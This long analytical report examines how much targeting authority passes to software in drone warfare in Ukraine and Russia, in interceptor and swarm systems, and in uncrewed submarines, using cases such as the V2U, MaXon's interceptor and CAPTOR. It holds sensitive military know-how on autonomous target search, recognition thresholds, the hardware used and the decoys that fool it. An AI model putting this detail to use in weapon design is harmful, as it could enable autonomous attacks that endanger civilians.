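Adoption was slow at first. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about half a percent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American research group, published a report titled *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. But Axe dates the first large-scale use of AI targeting on short-range FPV drones to 2025, and on "middle-strike" drones, which fly far behind the front, to spring 2026. By October 2026 dozens of Ukrainian units were using The Fourth Law's drone. The low price of the company's guidance module, about $50 to $100 in early 2025, must have helped. Every mass-produced version of Russia's Molniya drone now has basic terminal guidance, and Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 of one version in September 2025 alone.

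Terminal guidance can't help a drone that gets lost 100 kilometres from its target, so both armies use terrain matching on longer flights. The onboard computer works out the drone's position by comparing the camera's view with stored images of roads, rivers and other landmarks. Ukrainian long-range drones need this or a similar method to cross a strip of Russian jamming about 60 kilometres wide along the border. Planners choose the waypoints, often more than 1,000 per route, to avoid air defences.

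A drone can fly a very long way by itself without choosing its own target. One operator of the Lyutyi, a long-range drone that Ukraine uses against oil refineries, told CSIS about a mission against a target more than 1,250 kilometres away. Analysts had prepared a minute-by-minute plan of 15 to 20 pages for such missions, and an operator still flew most of the final approach by hand.

### From camera to dive

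Terminal guidance, however, works only if the link lasts until the pilot has seen the target. If long-range jamming cuts the link earlier, a drone can still hit a refinery, because refineries don't move. A truck will have moved, so the drone has to abort, fly on blindly or search for the truck without the pilot's help.

The shortage of operators also pushes armies towards autonomous target search. CSIS found that a typical FPV strike takes three to six people, including a pilot, an engineer and a commander who decides on the attack. In *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a Ukrainian drone developer with the call sign Walrus told Euromaidan Press that autonomy could let one operator strike several targets at once.

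A drone that searches for targets repeats a short sequence of steps many times a second. Its camera sends an image to a neural network, which developers have trained on labelled pictures of tanks, trucks and other objects. The network draws a box around anything that resembles one of them and gives it a label and a confidence score. The software then compares the score with a threshold that people set in advance, and this check replaces the pilot's decision. If the score is too low, the drone keeps searching. If it is high enough, the software uses ordinary terminal guidance to lock on, track the object from one image to the next and steer the drone into a dive.

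The threshold is hard to set well because most of what a drone flies over is not a target. In an invented example, a group of drones passes over 10 tanks and 990 cars, tractors and sheds. At a low threshold, the software flags 8 of the tanks and about 10 of the other objects. More than half of the attacks would then hit the wrong thing, even though the software correctly ignores 99 percent of the harmless objects. At a stricter threshold, it might flag 5 tanks and only 1 other object, but half of the tanks would escape. With a pilot checking each flagged object, the drones could use the low threshold and still avoid most of the mistakes.

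Distance makes all of this worse because the target takes up fewer pixels. In a camera image 640 pixels wide that covers an angle of 60 degrees, a tank 7 metres long takes up about 13 pixels at 300 metres and about 4 at 1 kilometre, which is too few to identify it. A longer lens would put more pixels on the tank but show less of the ground, so the drone would have to search for longer. CSIS reported in 2025 that the usual range of recognition in combat had grown from 300 metres to about 1 kilometre, and to 2 kilometres in the best conditions.

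Better recognition also takes more computing power, and a bigger computer is heavier, drains the battery faster and costs more, which is a serious problem for a weapon that can be used only once. Many developers shrink their models to fit on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer. Fog, rain and darkness degrade the picture, and good thermal cameras are expensive. A model can also fail because snow has covered the landscape it was trained on.

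Each side also tries to fool the other's software. Both armies put out inflatable tanks. Russia laid tyres on its bombers after Operation Spiderweb, and Russian crews have painted vehicles with zebra stripes. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says its software can recognise decoys by their shape, surface and heat. But an officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press that in battlefield tests the AI regularly missed targets that human pilots could see. Merlin Hipp, whose German company Lancelot Systems works with Ukraine, said its model identified Russian targets with over 80 percent certainty, but in his demonstration the scores were lower for vehicles further away.

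### Ukraine's test and its official position

In 2024, apparently mid-year, Ukrainian forces sent ten quadcopters towards Russian positions near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in a setting called "Terminator mode". The drones had no video feed or other link to an operator, and were to search an area and attack whatever they found. New Scientist magazine disclosed the test in June 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* gives the result as "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

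The only source for the story is Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker who told it to New Scientist at an event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. Kyiv has not confirmed it, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). The drones sent no pictures, so nobody watched them attack. Piloted drones inspected the area afterwards, but because that part of the front was heavily contested, they could more easily show who had died than which weapon had killed them. Kokhanovskyy makes autonomous weapons and wants Ukraine to loosen its rules on them. But he was admitting to something those rules forbid, which is some reason to believe him.

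AvBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* reports that his company has not repeated the test, and there is no sign that the Ukrainian army adopted the method more widely. One academic who spoke to New Scientist concluded that the test must have shown that drones fight better with people in the loop. That is plausible, since ten drones for two soldiers and a truck is not obviously better than what piloted drones achieve. But the legal ban and the risk to Ukraine's own troops would explain the apparent lack of further use equally well.

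Ukraine officially maintains that it does not field weapons that select and engage targets without human involvement, and it has supported United Nations resolutions that stress the human role in the use of force. According to an earlier Small Wars Journal article, *Line Crossed?* (2026), its rules also "prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage". This presumably means that a person has to choose the target, since a ban on all AI in the final stage would outlaw the terminal guidance that Ukraine uses openly. As of March 2025, Ukraine had no legal definition of an autonomous weapon to settle the matter, and officials at the embassy event said the government was discussing more flexible rules with defence companies.

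The ministry's description of its newer drones comes close to autonomous target search. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* relays the ministry's account of the middle-strike drones, which can hit Russian supplies up to 200 kilometres behind the front. An operator flies the drone to a chosen square on the map. The onboard system then takes over navigation and targeting, recognises military equipment, marks a valid target and dives. The account does not mention anybody approving the target. If an operator is still watching and confirms the mark, this is terminal guidance with automated help in finding targets; otherwise, it is autonomous target search within a small area.

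### What the wreckage of the V2U shows

Russia's V2U is the best-known candidate for a drone that regularly finds its own targets. Ukrainian military intelligence first noticed it in September 2024 at a public event in the Russian city of Kazan, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). In June 2025, when Russian forces were using the drone near Sumy in north-eastern Ukraine, the agency published details of its parts. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) reports that the agency described the V2U's key feature as its ability to search for and select targets by itself.

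The recovered drones contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer powerful enough to run image recognition in flight. They had only one satellite navigation module, which suggests that the designers expected jamming and relied on terrain matching. But according to United24 Media, the early examples also had a modem with a Ukrainian SIM card that let operators take manual control. A person could therefore have chosen the target even if the software was able to do so.

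CSIS's Russia study reports that V2Us recovered in June and July 2025 had a modem, while those from October and November had neither a modem nor any other way to communicate with an operator. Nobody could have picked a target for these later drones after launch. They could have dived at coordinates set before take-off, but they would not have needed image recognition for that, and the V2U's computer reportedly runs YOLOv5, a freely available network that finds objects in images. Autonomous target search is therefore the most likely explanation.

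Accounts of how the V2U behaves in flight are weaker evidence. In one reported case from May 2025, seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked. CSIS treats this as the drones' own decision, but V2Us recovered over the next two months still had modems, so an operator may have redirected the seven. CSIS also suggests that the drones recognise each other by painted marks on their wings, but says this is an inference. Almost all the technical evidence comes from Ukraine, whose experts have the wrecks but are not neutral.

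A second Russian case became public in August 2026. On 6 July, a small drone flew towards a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and killed three civilians. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) identifies it as a Molniya. Ukrainian investigators examined this wreck and other drones, some of them unexploded, and found Nvidia computers with unencrypted data. The data included pictures taken in flight and showed which objects the software was trained to recognise, such as propane tanks. According to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The New York Times, the Russian military programmed a rough target, such as a petrol station, and the software chose the exact target when the drone arrived.

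The software and images make this stronger evidence than anything public about the 2024 Ukrainian test. The drone's software may have made only a small choice, although several outlets, including Semafor, called the drone "fully autonomous". If people selected this petrol station, the software only decided which part of it to hit, which is close to terminal guidance. If they instead sent the drone to a district to find propane tanks, it was searching for targets. The software's choice of target may not have caused the three deaths, since the drone crashed before it reached the station.

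### Has anyone fielded full autonomy?

*Defining Autonomy*, a July 2026 CSIS paper on orchestration software, says that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy", where "edge" means on the weapon itself, and that Russia has come closest with the V2U. A few pages later it says that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine", which seems to contradict the first claim.

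Both statements can be true if they use "autonomous" in different senses. In the first, CSIS means a weapon that receives a goal and works out everything else, including its route, its target and how to strike. No recovered V2U is known to do this. People give it a mission and load the terrain images before launch. The second statement fits the American directive's much lower standard, which depends on whether a person or the weapon selects the target. The V2U without a modem probably meets that standard, as the Harpy did decades earlier.

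The same confusion appears in interviews that Euromaidan Press published in spring 2026. After more than a dozen of them, the publication concluded that fully autonomous weapons "don't exist yet", while Walrus says that both sides already have the capability but do not use it widely. Another programmer said that nobody had made independent search and attack reliable at scale. The most reasonable reading is that Russia has used some weapons that find their own targets and Ukraine has probably done so at least once, but that a person still picks the target in the great majority of drone attacks. Nobody outside the Russian military seems to know how many V2Us have flown without a link.

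### A larger search area, but the same kind of decision

The four questions from the first section show what each response to jamming has changed.

| Response | Decision delegated | Area and time | Can people call it back? | What follows from an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fibre-optic cable | None | None | Yes, unless the cable breaks | The pilot hits the wrong thing |
| Terminal guidance | How to reach a chosen vehicle | About the last 500 metres, for seconds | Only if the link survives | A miss, or a hit on something nearby |
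| Terrain matching | How to reach a chosen place | Up to hundreds of kilometres | Only with a working link | A drone that gets lost and crashes |
| Autonomous target search | Which object to attack | An area set before launch, within the V2U's range of 40 to 60 kilometres | Not without a link | An attack on civilians or friendly troops |

The biggest change is in the last row, where the machine has the authority to engage and nobody can take it back. Even there, the drone chooses only which truck or tank to hit, which is a tactical decision. A headquarters makes the operational decision, such as using this month's attacks to cut the supply roads. Ukraine's ministry has such a programme, called "Logistics Lockdown". Its planning software helps to choose flight paths around Russian radars and jammers, but people made the decision to attack supplies in the rear.

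Weapons that search by camera can make a different kind of mistake from the Harpy. The Harpy searches for radar emissions, and a radar that tracks aircraft near a front line is usually military. A drone that recognizes targets by shape can mistake a civilian truck for an army one because they look so similar. The V2U's computer and a hobby-grade camera are also cheap enough for an army to send out such weapons in large numbers. At that scale, a mistake rate that was tolerable for a few expensive missiles could kill many more people, even if no machine ever decides anything larger than which vehicle to attack.

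## Do interceptor drones and swarms move decisions from people to software?

Air defence puts more time pressure on people than most jobs in the drone war, because the attacker chooses when to attack and with how many drones. Russia's main weapon for these attacks is the Shahed, an Iranian-designed drone that flies hundreds of kilometres and explodes on impact. Russia builds its own versions under the name Geran. In December 2025 it launched 5,131 drones, or 166 a night, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation that evaluates Ukrainian air force reports. About 38 percent were decoys. In April 2026 the monthly total reached a record 6,583, about 219 a night, including 4,335 strike drones, according to a count by the Institute for Science and International Security that appears in ThreatCluster's *Monthly Analysis Of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine*.

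Russia's heaviest attacks are far larger than average. Panasyuk reports in *Ukraine is strengthening its air defences using AI and interceptor drones* that Russia launched 1,500 drones and 56 missiles within 48 hours in spring 2026. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said that Ukraine had intercepted 94 percent of the long-range drones. At that rate, about 90 would have got through.

The drones are also getting faster. A standard propeller-driven Shahed cruises at about 185 km/h, while the jet-powered Geran-4 reaches 500 to 600 km/h. Jets made up around 15 percent of the long-range attack drones in June 2026. Russia used five times as many in July, and by August they made up as much as two-thirds of some attacks, according to *Jet-powered UAVs make up two-thirds of some Russian strike packages* (Rozouvan, 2026). Ukraine's mobile fire groups, which shoot at drones from vehicles, used to have about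 a minute to react. *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills* (Katola, 2026) reports that they can have as little as six seconds against faster drones. The higher speed alone would cut a minute to about 20 seconds, so the six-second figure probably describes a drone that the crew also noticed late.

Ukraine increasingly relies on interceptors, which are small, cheap drones that chase and destroy the attackers. An air force commander told UNITED24 Media that they account for about 30 percent of the aerial targets Ukraine destroys. But a pilot can chase only one Shahed at a time, and good pilots are scarce. Of more than 300 Ukrainian air force crews, 66 shot down over ten Shaheds each in a year and 170 shot down none, according to dev.ua's *Out of over three hundred crews of the Air Force*. Some of the 170 may have been stationed where few Shaheds flew.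 Either way, a system that needs fewer pilots is very attractive.

### One interception, step by step

By early June 2026, an interceptor made by the Kyiv startup MaXon Systems had shot down Shaheds in the Kharkiv region with very little piloting. According to the drone news site DroneXL (2026), the operator presses one button to launch the interceptor, a small fixed-wing drone, which climbs to a set altitude and waits. The operator then selects an incoming Shahed on a screen fed by radar and presses "Start". The interceptor flies towards the Shahed on autopilot, using radio beacons and its own sensors because jamming makes satellite navigation unreliable. When it gets close, image recognition finds the Shahed and terminal guidance steers the interceptor into it.

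| Step | Who or what decides |
|---|---|
| Radar detects an object and shows it on the screen | Software |
| The interceptor takes off and waits | The operator, with the first button |
| A particular object becomes the target | The operator, with the second button |
| The interceptor flies to the target | Software, though the operator can set the speed and method of approach |
| The camera confirms a Shahed and the interceptor hits it | Software, unless the operator cancels |

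The operator can cancel the attack at any moment, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian AI Interceptors Are Now Downing Russian Shahed Drones Autonomously*.

The system became known for automating 95 percent of an interception. *Next-generation interceptors*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, gives this as the automated share of the full cycle from launch to destruction. DroneXL instead reports that 90 to 95 percent of interceptions in the Kharkiv test were autonomous, with pilots making only minor corrections. Neither figure measures how much authority the machine has. Engineers could automate 99 percent of the work and leave engagement authority entirely with the operator, or they could take all of that authority from the operator by automating only the choice of target.

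The operator exercises full engagement authority with the second button, deciding that a particular dot on the screen is hostile and worth a $3,500 interceptor now, ahead of the other dots. But the operator chooses from a radar track, before the interceptor's camera has seen anything. If the dot is a decoy, the operator may waste an interceptor, and if it is a friendly aircraft, the recognition software has to detect the mistake or somebody has to cancel the attack in time.

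By this measure MaXon's system has less authority than the decades-old Phalanx gun, which can open fire on its own. It also works only within a radius of 30 kilometres, stays airborne for at most 70 minutes and pursues only one kind of target, which is uncrewed. A mistake would usually do far less harm than one by the V2U, which looks for targets on the ground, among people.

The system doesn't yet solve the problem of speed. An interceptor flying at 250 km/h catches a propeller-driven Shahed one kilometre ahead in just under a minute. It could never catch a jet-powered Geran-4 from behind, because the Geran-4 flies faster than the interceptor's top speed of 300 km/h. MaXon says it is working on a version for jet-powered drones.

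### When one person approves for many machines

SkyFall, another Ukrainian manufacturer, is testing interceptors that launch automatically when radar detects an attack, according to a second article by DroneXL (2026), based on reporting by The New York Times. Automatic launch does not necessarily transfer much authority to software. MaXon's interceptor already takes off before anyone has chosen its target, so software could launch it without changing who decides on the attack. Authority would move if the interceptor also chose a target and attacked unless somebody stopped it, which would put the operator on the loop instead of in it.

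The word "autonomous" doesn't show which of these a company has built. РБК-Україна's *В Україні показали роботу першого повністю автономного перехоплювача дронів*, a July 2026 news story, calls the LITAVR the world's first fully autonomous quadcopter-type interceptor because it takes off and chases its target by itself. *Helsing Developed the Contra Autonomous AI-Controlled Air Defense System* (Safronov, 2026) reports that the AI in the German company's air defence system controls the interceptors independently. Either system could still require a person to approve the target.

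Ukraine's plans mostly keep a person approving interceptions, but make each person responsible for more machines. MaXon's chief executive, Oleksiy Solntsev, wants one operator to run several launch stations from tens or hundreds of kilometres away, much as a Patriot command post controls several launchers. Davyd Aloian, deputy secretary of Ukraine's National Security and Defence Council, imagines a network covering far more than one battery, in which "one day we will have only like 10 guys" responsible for approving interceptions, he said in Defense One's *Thanks largely to robots, Ukraine is now talking about winning*.

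Ten people would have had plenty of time to approve each interception in the 48-hour attack if the drones had arrived evenly. The 1,500 drones amounted to about one every two minutes, or one approval per person every 19 minutes. But drones come in waves. If 300 arrived within ten minutes, for example, each person would have 20 seconds per drone, with no allowance for interceptors that miss and need a second attempt. Colonel Ivan Pavlenko, Ukraine's head of electronic and cyber warfare, says that when Russia launches hundreds of drones together, they spread out over a 200-kilometre flight and do not arrive simultaneously, which gives the defenders time to react. Faster drones would reduce that time, and better coordination among them could remove most of it.

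The planned ALITA system would reportedly launch 64 interceptors under human control. That could mean 64 separate approvals, each for a target that a person has looked at. It could also mean one approval for the whole salvo, with the operator approving only a description of the targets, such as "everything in this sector that flies like a Shahed". A person would be in the loop either way, but with a single approval, the authority to choose and engage individual targets would pass to the software.

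### How a swarm divides its work

An operator with 64 interceptors needs software to decide which one chases which Shahed. An operator with many attack drones has the same problem. In *Still significant limits on UAV swarms*, Rozouvan says Pavlenko defines swarming as AI-enabled software that coordinates several drones to strike a target at the same time without an operator's involvement. By this definition, even a very large Russian attack is not a swarm, because the drones don't coordinate.

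The division of tasks can be simple. Suppose people have given two drones an area and two targets in it, a truck and a radar. Drone A is 2 minutes from the truck and 3 from the radar, while drone B is 4 minutes from the truck and 9 from the radar. If A took the truck because it was nearest, B would need 9 minutes to reach the radar. Software that compares both arrangements sends A to the radar and B to the truck, so both targets are reached within 4 minutes. If a drone crashes on the way, the software repeats the comparison with those that remain.

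A commander might also care much more about the radar than the truck. The software can account for this only if somebody has specified how much more, for example that losing a minute on the radar is as bad as losing five on the truck. People still set the area and the priorities in this example, and the software works out which drone goes where and in what order.

The Ukrainian company Swarmer makes the best-known software of this kind. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* reports that by mid-2025 Ukrainian forces had used it on more than a hundred missions, in which the drones decided which would strike first and adapted if one failed. These teams were small, but the same article says AI systems could control hundreds of drones at once, while a human pilot struggles to operate more than five.

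Yet in July 2026, about a year later, Pavlenko said that swarming software "is not combat proven yet". He may not consider a team of drones a swarm if it is small or if operators still choose its target. A hundred missions also don't show that the software works unless we know how many succeeded. Swarmer has probably shown that drones can divide a task among themselves in combat, but not that a large group can fight without its operators.

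The next step also looks modest. Companies in Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology cluster, are developing swarms of interceptors, with one line of work on central control and another on communication between the drones. According to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Developing AI-Driven Drone Swarms to Counter Russian Shaheds*, the most realistic near-term result is one operator controlling several interceptors without piloting each of them. An American demonstration went further in that a group of Altius-700 drones, released from a Black Hawk helicopter, detected targets and exchanged data among themselves (Militarnyi, *In the U.S., a Black Hawk Helicopter Deployed a Swarm*, 2026). However, nobody in the demonstration was seriously jamming the drones or trying to shoot them down.

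### Delta and Svod

A swarm's software manages one group of drones, while orchestration software can cover a whole front. Ukraine uses around 400 types of drones, and hundreds of thousands of drones every month, according to CSIS. Somebody has to know whose drone is where, which drones are about to collide, and whether another unit is already attacking the same tank.

Ukraine does much of this with Delta, which volunteers started in 2016 as a digital map to show soldiers in the Donbas what was in front of them. It now combines data from reconnaissance drones, commercial satellites, microphones that detect engines, electronic warfare sensors and allied intelligence. Civilians can add sightings through a chatbot. Soldiers use Delta to keep drones out of each other's way, tell friend from foe, send messages, and watch live video that AI helps analyse.

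Russia is rushing to build an equivalent called Svod. Its drone units also use Glaz/Groza, which civilian developers created to meet demand from the front. Moscow has effectively shelved a 20-year-old project for an ambitious, top-down command system in favour of these more practical tools. The American counterpart, the Maven Smart System, began as a tool for intelligence and targeting, so it is less suited to directing thousands of drones.

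Delta and Glaz/Groza grew because units wanted a better map and fewer collisions, which is some evidence against a deliberate plan to hand command to machines. Their history also fits the pattern of gradual delegation, since a map that shows every target and every available drone already contains most of the information needed to suggest which drone should attack which target.

### Is the software the weapon?

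In a July 2026 CSIS paper on orchestration software, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that the American definition of an autonomous weapon should include such software. They note that the Pentagon's test depends on who selects and engages the target, not on what the system is made of. Software that picks a target and sends a drone would therefore meet the test, even though it runs on a server. If the rules for testing and accountability apply only to the drone, they will not cover the software that makes the lethal decision.

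One objection is that recommending a target is different from having the authority to attack it, just as a staff officer can put a bridge on a target list without having the authority to bomb it. CSIS's description of a typical drone strike includes a commander who decides whether to attack. Today's orchestration software would therefore not count as an autonomous weapon even under the proposed definition, as long as it actually has to wait for that decision.

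Bondar and Mande also state a much broader version of their proposal, which would cover any software agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". This version is harder to defend. It could include a program that schedules fuel deliveries, because a bomber can't attack without fuel. The narrower version is better because it depends on what happens if no person acts on the software's output. The software has engagement authority if the drone then takes off and attacks, but has only made a recommendation if the drone stays on the ground. When the software has engagement authority, it would be odd to regulate the drone but not the software.

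Even so, there is a good case for testing orchestration software as if it were a weapon before it gets that authority. Removing the approval step may take only a change of settings. If that change were made during a mass attack, nobody would have time to find out how often the software picks the wrong target.

### Wider tactical control, for now

One person approving many interceptions can engage more targets than a pilot flying one drone, but each approval is still a tactical decision about whether to shoot down a particular Shahed. A swarm that works out which drone strikes first is also making a tactical decision. Ukraine has not demonstrated either MaXon's interceptor or Swarmer's software running a campaign.

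A national network like the one Aloian describes could change this. Suppose 150 Shaheds are heading for two cities and a power station, and only 100 interceptors are ready. Software that matches interceptors to targets also determines which 50 drones get no interceptor, and therefore what probably gets hit. Over a month, it might keep sending interceptors from a quiet region to a busy one until the quiet region has almost none left. Choosing what to defend and what to leave exposed, over weeks and across a country, is an operational decision, and the ten people could approve every interception without making it.

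Whether people still make the decisions depends on who sets the priorities. If a headquarters ranks the power station above the warehouses, decides how many interceptors each region must hold in reserve, and revises both as the war changes, the software is carrying out a defence plan that people made. If the software works out the rankings itself from past attacks, and the staff only look at the interception rate, the software is running part of the air defence campaign. Petrov's *Ukrainian Defence Minister outlines UAV interception gains and capability shortfalls* gives the minister's figures for Ukraine, where the rate rose from 83 to 91 percent. A commander who sees the rate rise like that has little reason to ask how the software chose which drones to let through.

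## Must uncrewed submarines decide for themselves?

A drone pilot in Ukraine loses contact when the enemy jams the radio, but an uncrewed submarine on a long voyage is out of contact most of the time, even in peacetime, because seawater blocks most radio signals. This does not necessarily mean that the submarine needs authority to attack by itself to be useful as a weapon.

### Why radio fails under water

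Seawater conducts electricity, so a radio wave entering it drives small electric currents, which turn the wave's energy into heat. The usual measure of this loss is the skin depth, the distance over which the wave's strength falls to about 37 percent of its initial value. In seawater, the skin depth in metres is roughly 250 divided by the square root of the frequency in hertz.

| Frequency | Skin depth | Strength left 20 metres down |
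|---|---|---|
| 76 Hz | About 29 m | About 50 percent |
| 10 kHz | About 2.5 m | About 0.03 percent |
| 1 MHz | About 0.25 m | Practically nothing |

Live video from a drone needs frequencies far above 1 MHz, so nobody can steer a submerged vehicle the way a pilot steers an FPV drone.

Low frequencies reach deeper, but they carry little data and need enormous transmitters. Until 2004 the US Navy ran a 76 Hz system with one antenna about 52 kilometres long. It could send only a few characters a minute, so the navy used it to tell submarines to open another link. Stations that transmit at 3 to 30 kHz can send around 300 bits per second, but only to submarines within a few tens of metres of the surface. Submarines can only receive these signals, because they cannot carry a transmitter large enough to send them.

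A large uncrewed vehicle trailing a long wire antenna might therefore receive a short order to stop or come home, but it could not use the same link to report what it had found. This makes it easier for a headquarters to recall the vehicle than to approve a particular attack.

### Sound, buoys and masts

Sound travels much further than radio under water, but slowly. *A Survey on Underwater Acoustic Sensor Networks* (2017) puts its speed at about 1,500 metres per second. A message therefore takes about 67 seconds to travel 100 kilometres, and a question and its answer take more than two minutes.

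The links also carry very little data. According to *State-of-the-Art Underwater Vehicles and Technologies Enabling Smart Ocean* (2024), low-frequency sound can carry messages for tens or hundreds of kilometres, but only at tens to hundreds of bits per second. *A Survey on Sensor-based Planning and Control for Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (2026) gives a lower maximum range of 20 kilometres. At 100 bits per second, a small 50-kilobyte picture would take over an hour to send, while a 20-letter message would take less than two seconds.

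Vehicles can work within this limit by interpreting the sonar data themselves. *Autonomous Systems in the Underwater Domain* (Furgolle, 2026), a study for the French Institute of International Relations, describes onboard processors that classify and locate objects, then report them in short text messages. An officer on shore could approve an attack based on such a message, but would not see the sonar data behind the software's classification. The enemy's underwater microphones may also pick up the transmission.

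A vehicle can use ordinary radio if it surfaces, raises a mast or sends up a buoy on a cable. Furgolle considers these methods poorly suited to small vehicles, and all of them put something at or near the surface, where radar or a passing aircraft might find it. A navy can also connect a chain of seabed relays to the coast by optical fibre, as China seems to have done in part of the South China Sea. Such a chain is much less useful off an enemy's coast than near home.

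### What navies had built by late 2026

Boeing's Orca is the US Navy's best-known large uncrewed submarine. In July 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, found that repeated setbacks had delayed it by around five years (O'Connor, 2026, *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk*). FORCE India's *Beneath the Waves* reports that the first prototype began sea trials in 2023 and that the navy is considering such vehicles for offensive minelaying. If Orca laid mines at a place its owners had picked, it would not have to choose a ship to attack.

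In March 2026 the navy and the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit also chose the Dive-XL, made by the American company Anduril, for a separate programme. *US Navy partners with Anduril to develop XL underwater vessel* (Fletcher, 2026) gives its range as more than 2,000 nautical miles. It can carry three payload modules, which may hold smaller drones for surveillance or attack. Large uncrewed submarines generally cruise at 5 to 10 knots, so travelling 2,000 nautical miles at 5 knots would take almost 17 days.

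Australia is spending A$1.7 billion on a related vehicle, the Ghost Shark. The Australian Department of Defence's *Equipping the Royal Australian Navy with next generation autonomous undersea vehicles* (2025) lists long-range surveillance and strike among the Ghost Shark's tasks, but does not specify who would authorise a strike. The first production vehicle left the factory in autumn 2025, and "dozens" are to follow, according to Breaking Defense's *First Ghost Shark Extra Large AUV delivered to Australian navy* (2025). The Ghost Shark's exact endurance and sensors are secret.

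Northrop Grumman designed the Manta Ray for much longer missions. It glides forward by changing its buoyancy to sink or rise, which takes far less energy than running a propeller all the time. *Manta Ray UUV Prototype Completes In-Water Testing* (2024), from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, reports successful trials off California in February and March 2024. The vehicle has several payload bays, but the announcement mentions neither weapons nor authority to attack. O'Connor puts operational use about a decade away.

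China showed two extra-large underwater vehicles at a parade in September 2025. Official commentary described one, the AJX002, as a minelaying system. Naval News' *China's New Giant Underwater Drone Increases Naval Mine Threat Around Taiwan* estimates its range at 1,000 nautical miles or more. Apart from a small sonar for avoiding obstacles, the AJX002 has no visible sensors that could find a ship, and its antenna probably works only at the surface. The other vehicle, the HSU100, has masts and sonar along its sides, so it is better equipped to search.

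At least two much larger Chinese prototypes, 45 metres long, are in sea trials, according to Covert Shores' *Chinese Navy (PLAN) Extra-Large & Extra-Extra-Large Underwater Vehicles*. The site expects China to arm its vehicles with torpedoes before Western navies do. However, Bruce Jones of the Brookings Institution told Newsweek that nobody outside China can tell whether the vehicles on show are operational or "a form of misdirection".

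The only reported success against a warship came on 15 December 2025, when Ukraine's security service said that its Sub Sea Baby underwater drones had disabled a Russian submarine in the port of Novorossiysk. Russia denied any damage. TWZ's *Ukraine Claims World's First Underwater Drone Attack On Russian Submarine* (2025) points out that the service's video shows an explosion beside the submarine but no drone. Even if Ukraine's account is right, people could have chosen the target days earlier, because the submarine was lying at a pier. The drone's software may only have had to find the way through a crowded harbour. Ukraine has revealed little about the drone's guidance, so an operator might also have steered it for part of the route.

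No owner of an uncrewed submarine has publicly announced that the vessel may choose a target and attack without a person's approval. Furgolle finds that autonomous underwater vehicles still largely follow programmed routines, and that navies use them mainly for surveillance and dealing with mines.

### What a vehicle can do without calling home

Surveillance requires no authority to attack. The vehicle can record what it hears and report when it next comes up. If it reports once a day, a detection will be 12 hours old on average, and a ship travelling at 15 knots will have moved 180 nautical miles. The report will be too late for an attack on the ship but still useful for learning which routes a navy uses.

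Minelaying also works without contact, because the crew on shore can choose the location in advance. A vehicle like the AJX002 may make only minor decisions itself, such as how to avoid a rock, but the mine it releases then selects which ship to sink.

A list of fixed targets is enough for an uncrewed submarine to attack piers, bridges and moored ships. The submarine has to check that it has reached the right place and, if the target is a ship, that the ship is still there. If the ship has gone, the submarine can be programmed to leave. This delegates about as much to the submarine as Ukraine delegates to a long-range drone sent to attack a refinery.

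The case for letting a vehicle decide is stronger when the target moves. Suppose a vehicle hears a warship passing at 15 knots and needs 20 minutes to rise, send a report and receive permission to attack. By then the warship is 5 nautical miles further on, and a vehicle that does 10 knots will never catch up. A long-range torpedo might still reach the warship, but the vehicle may have revealed its position by transmitting.

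Here a navy does have to choose between missing some targets and letting the submarine decide to attack. Some planners want vehicles that can search for targets. In 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit asked companies for one-way attack drones that submarines could launch to find and destroy enemy ships. But a navy might reasonably accept missing some targets, especially before a war, when sinking the wrong ship could start one. Being out of contact makes a submarine's authority to attack more useful for some missions, but not necessary for all of them.

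Isolation also makes delegation riskier. Nobody on shore will notice if a sensor fails or the vehicle drifts into a neighbouring country's waters. The enemy might also capture it. Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have taken two American underwater vehicles in the Strait of Hormuz in September 2026. An armed vehicle would give its captors a weapon and perhaps its target list.

### Mines that choose their targets

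Navies delegated attacks to isolated underwater weapons long ago. The American CAPTOR, in service from 1979 to 2001, was a torpedo in a capsule anchored to the seabed. It listened for passing vessels and compared their sounds with those of hostile submarines, so it could ignore surface ships and friendly submarines. When it found a match, it released the torpedo. The US Navy wanted to use CAPTOR to block the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain in a war with the Soviet Union.

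CAPTOR is a clear case of bounded autonomy. People decided where to lay the mines and which kind of target the mines could attack. The torpedo reached about 7.3 kilometres, so one mine could threaten roughly 170 square kilometres. The time limit was looser than the Harpy's nine hours, since a mine could wait for weeks or months.

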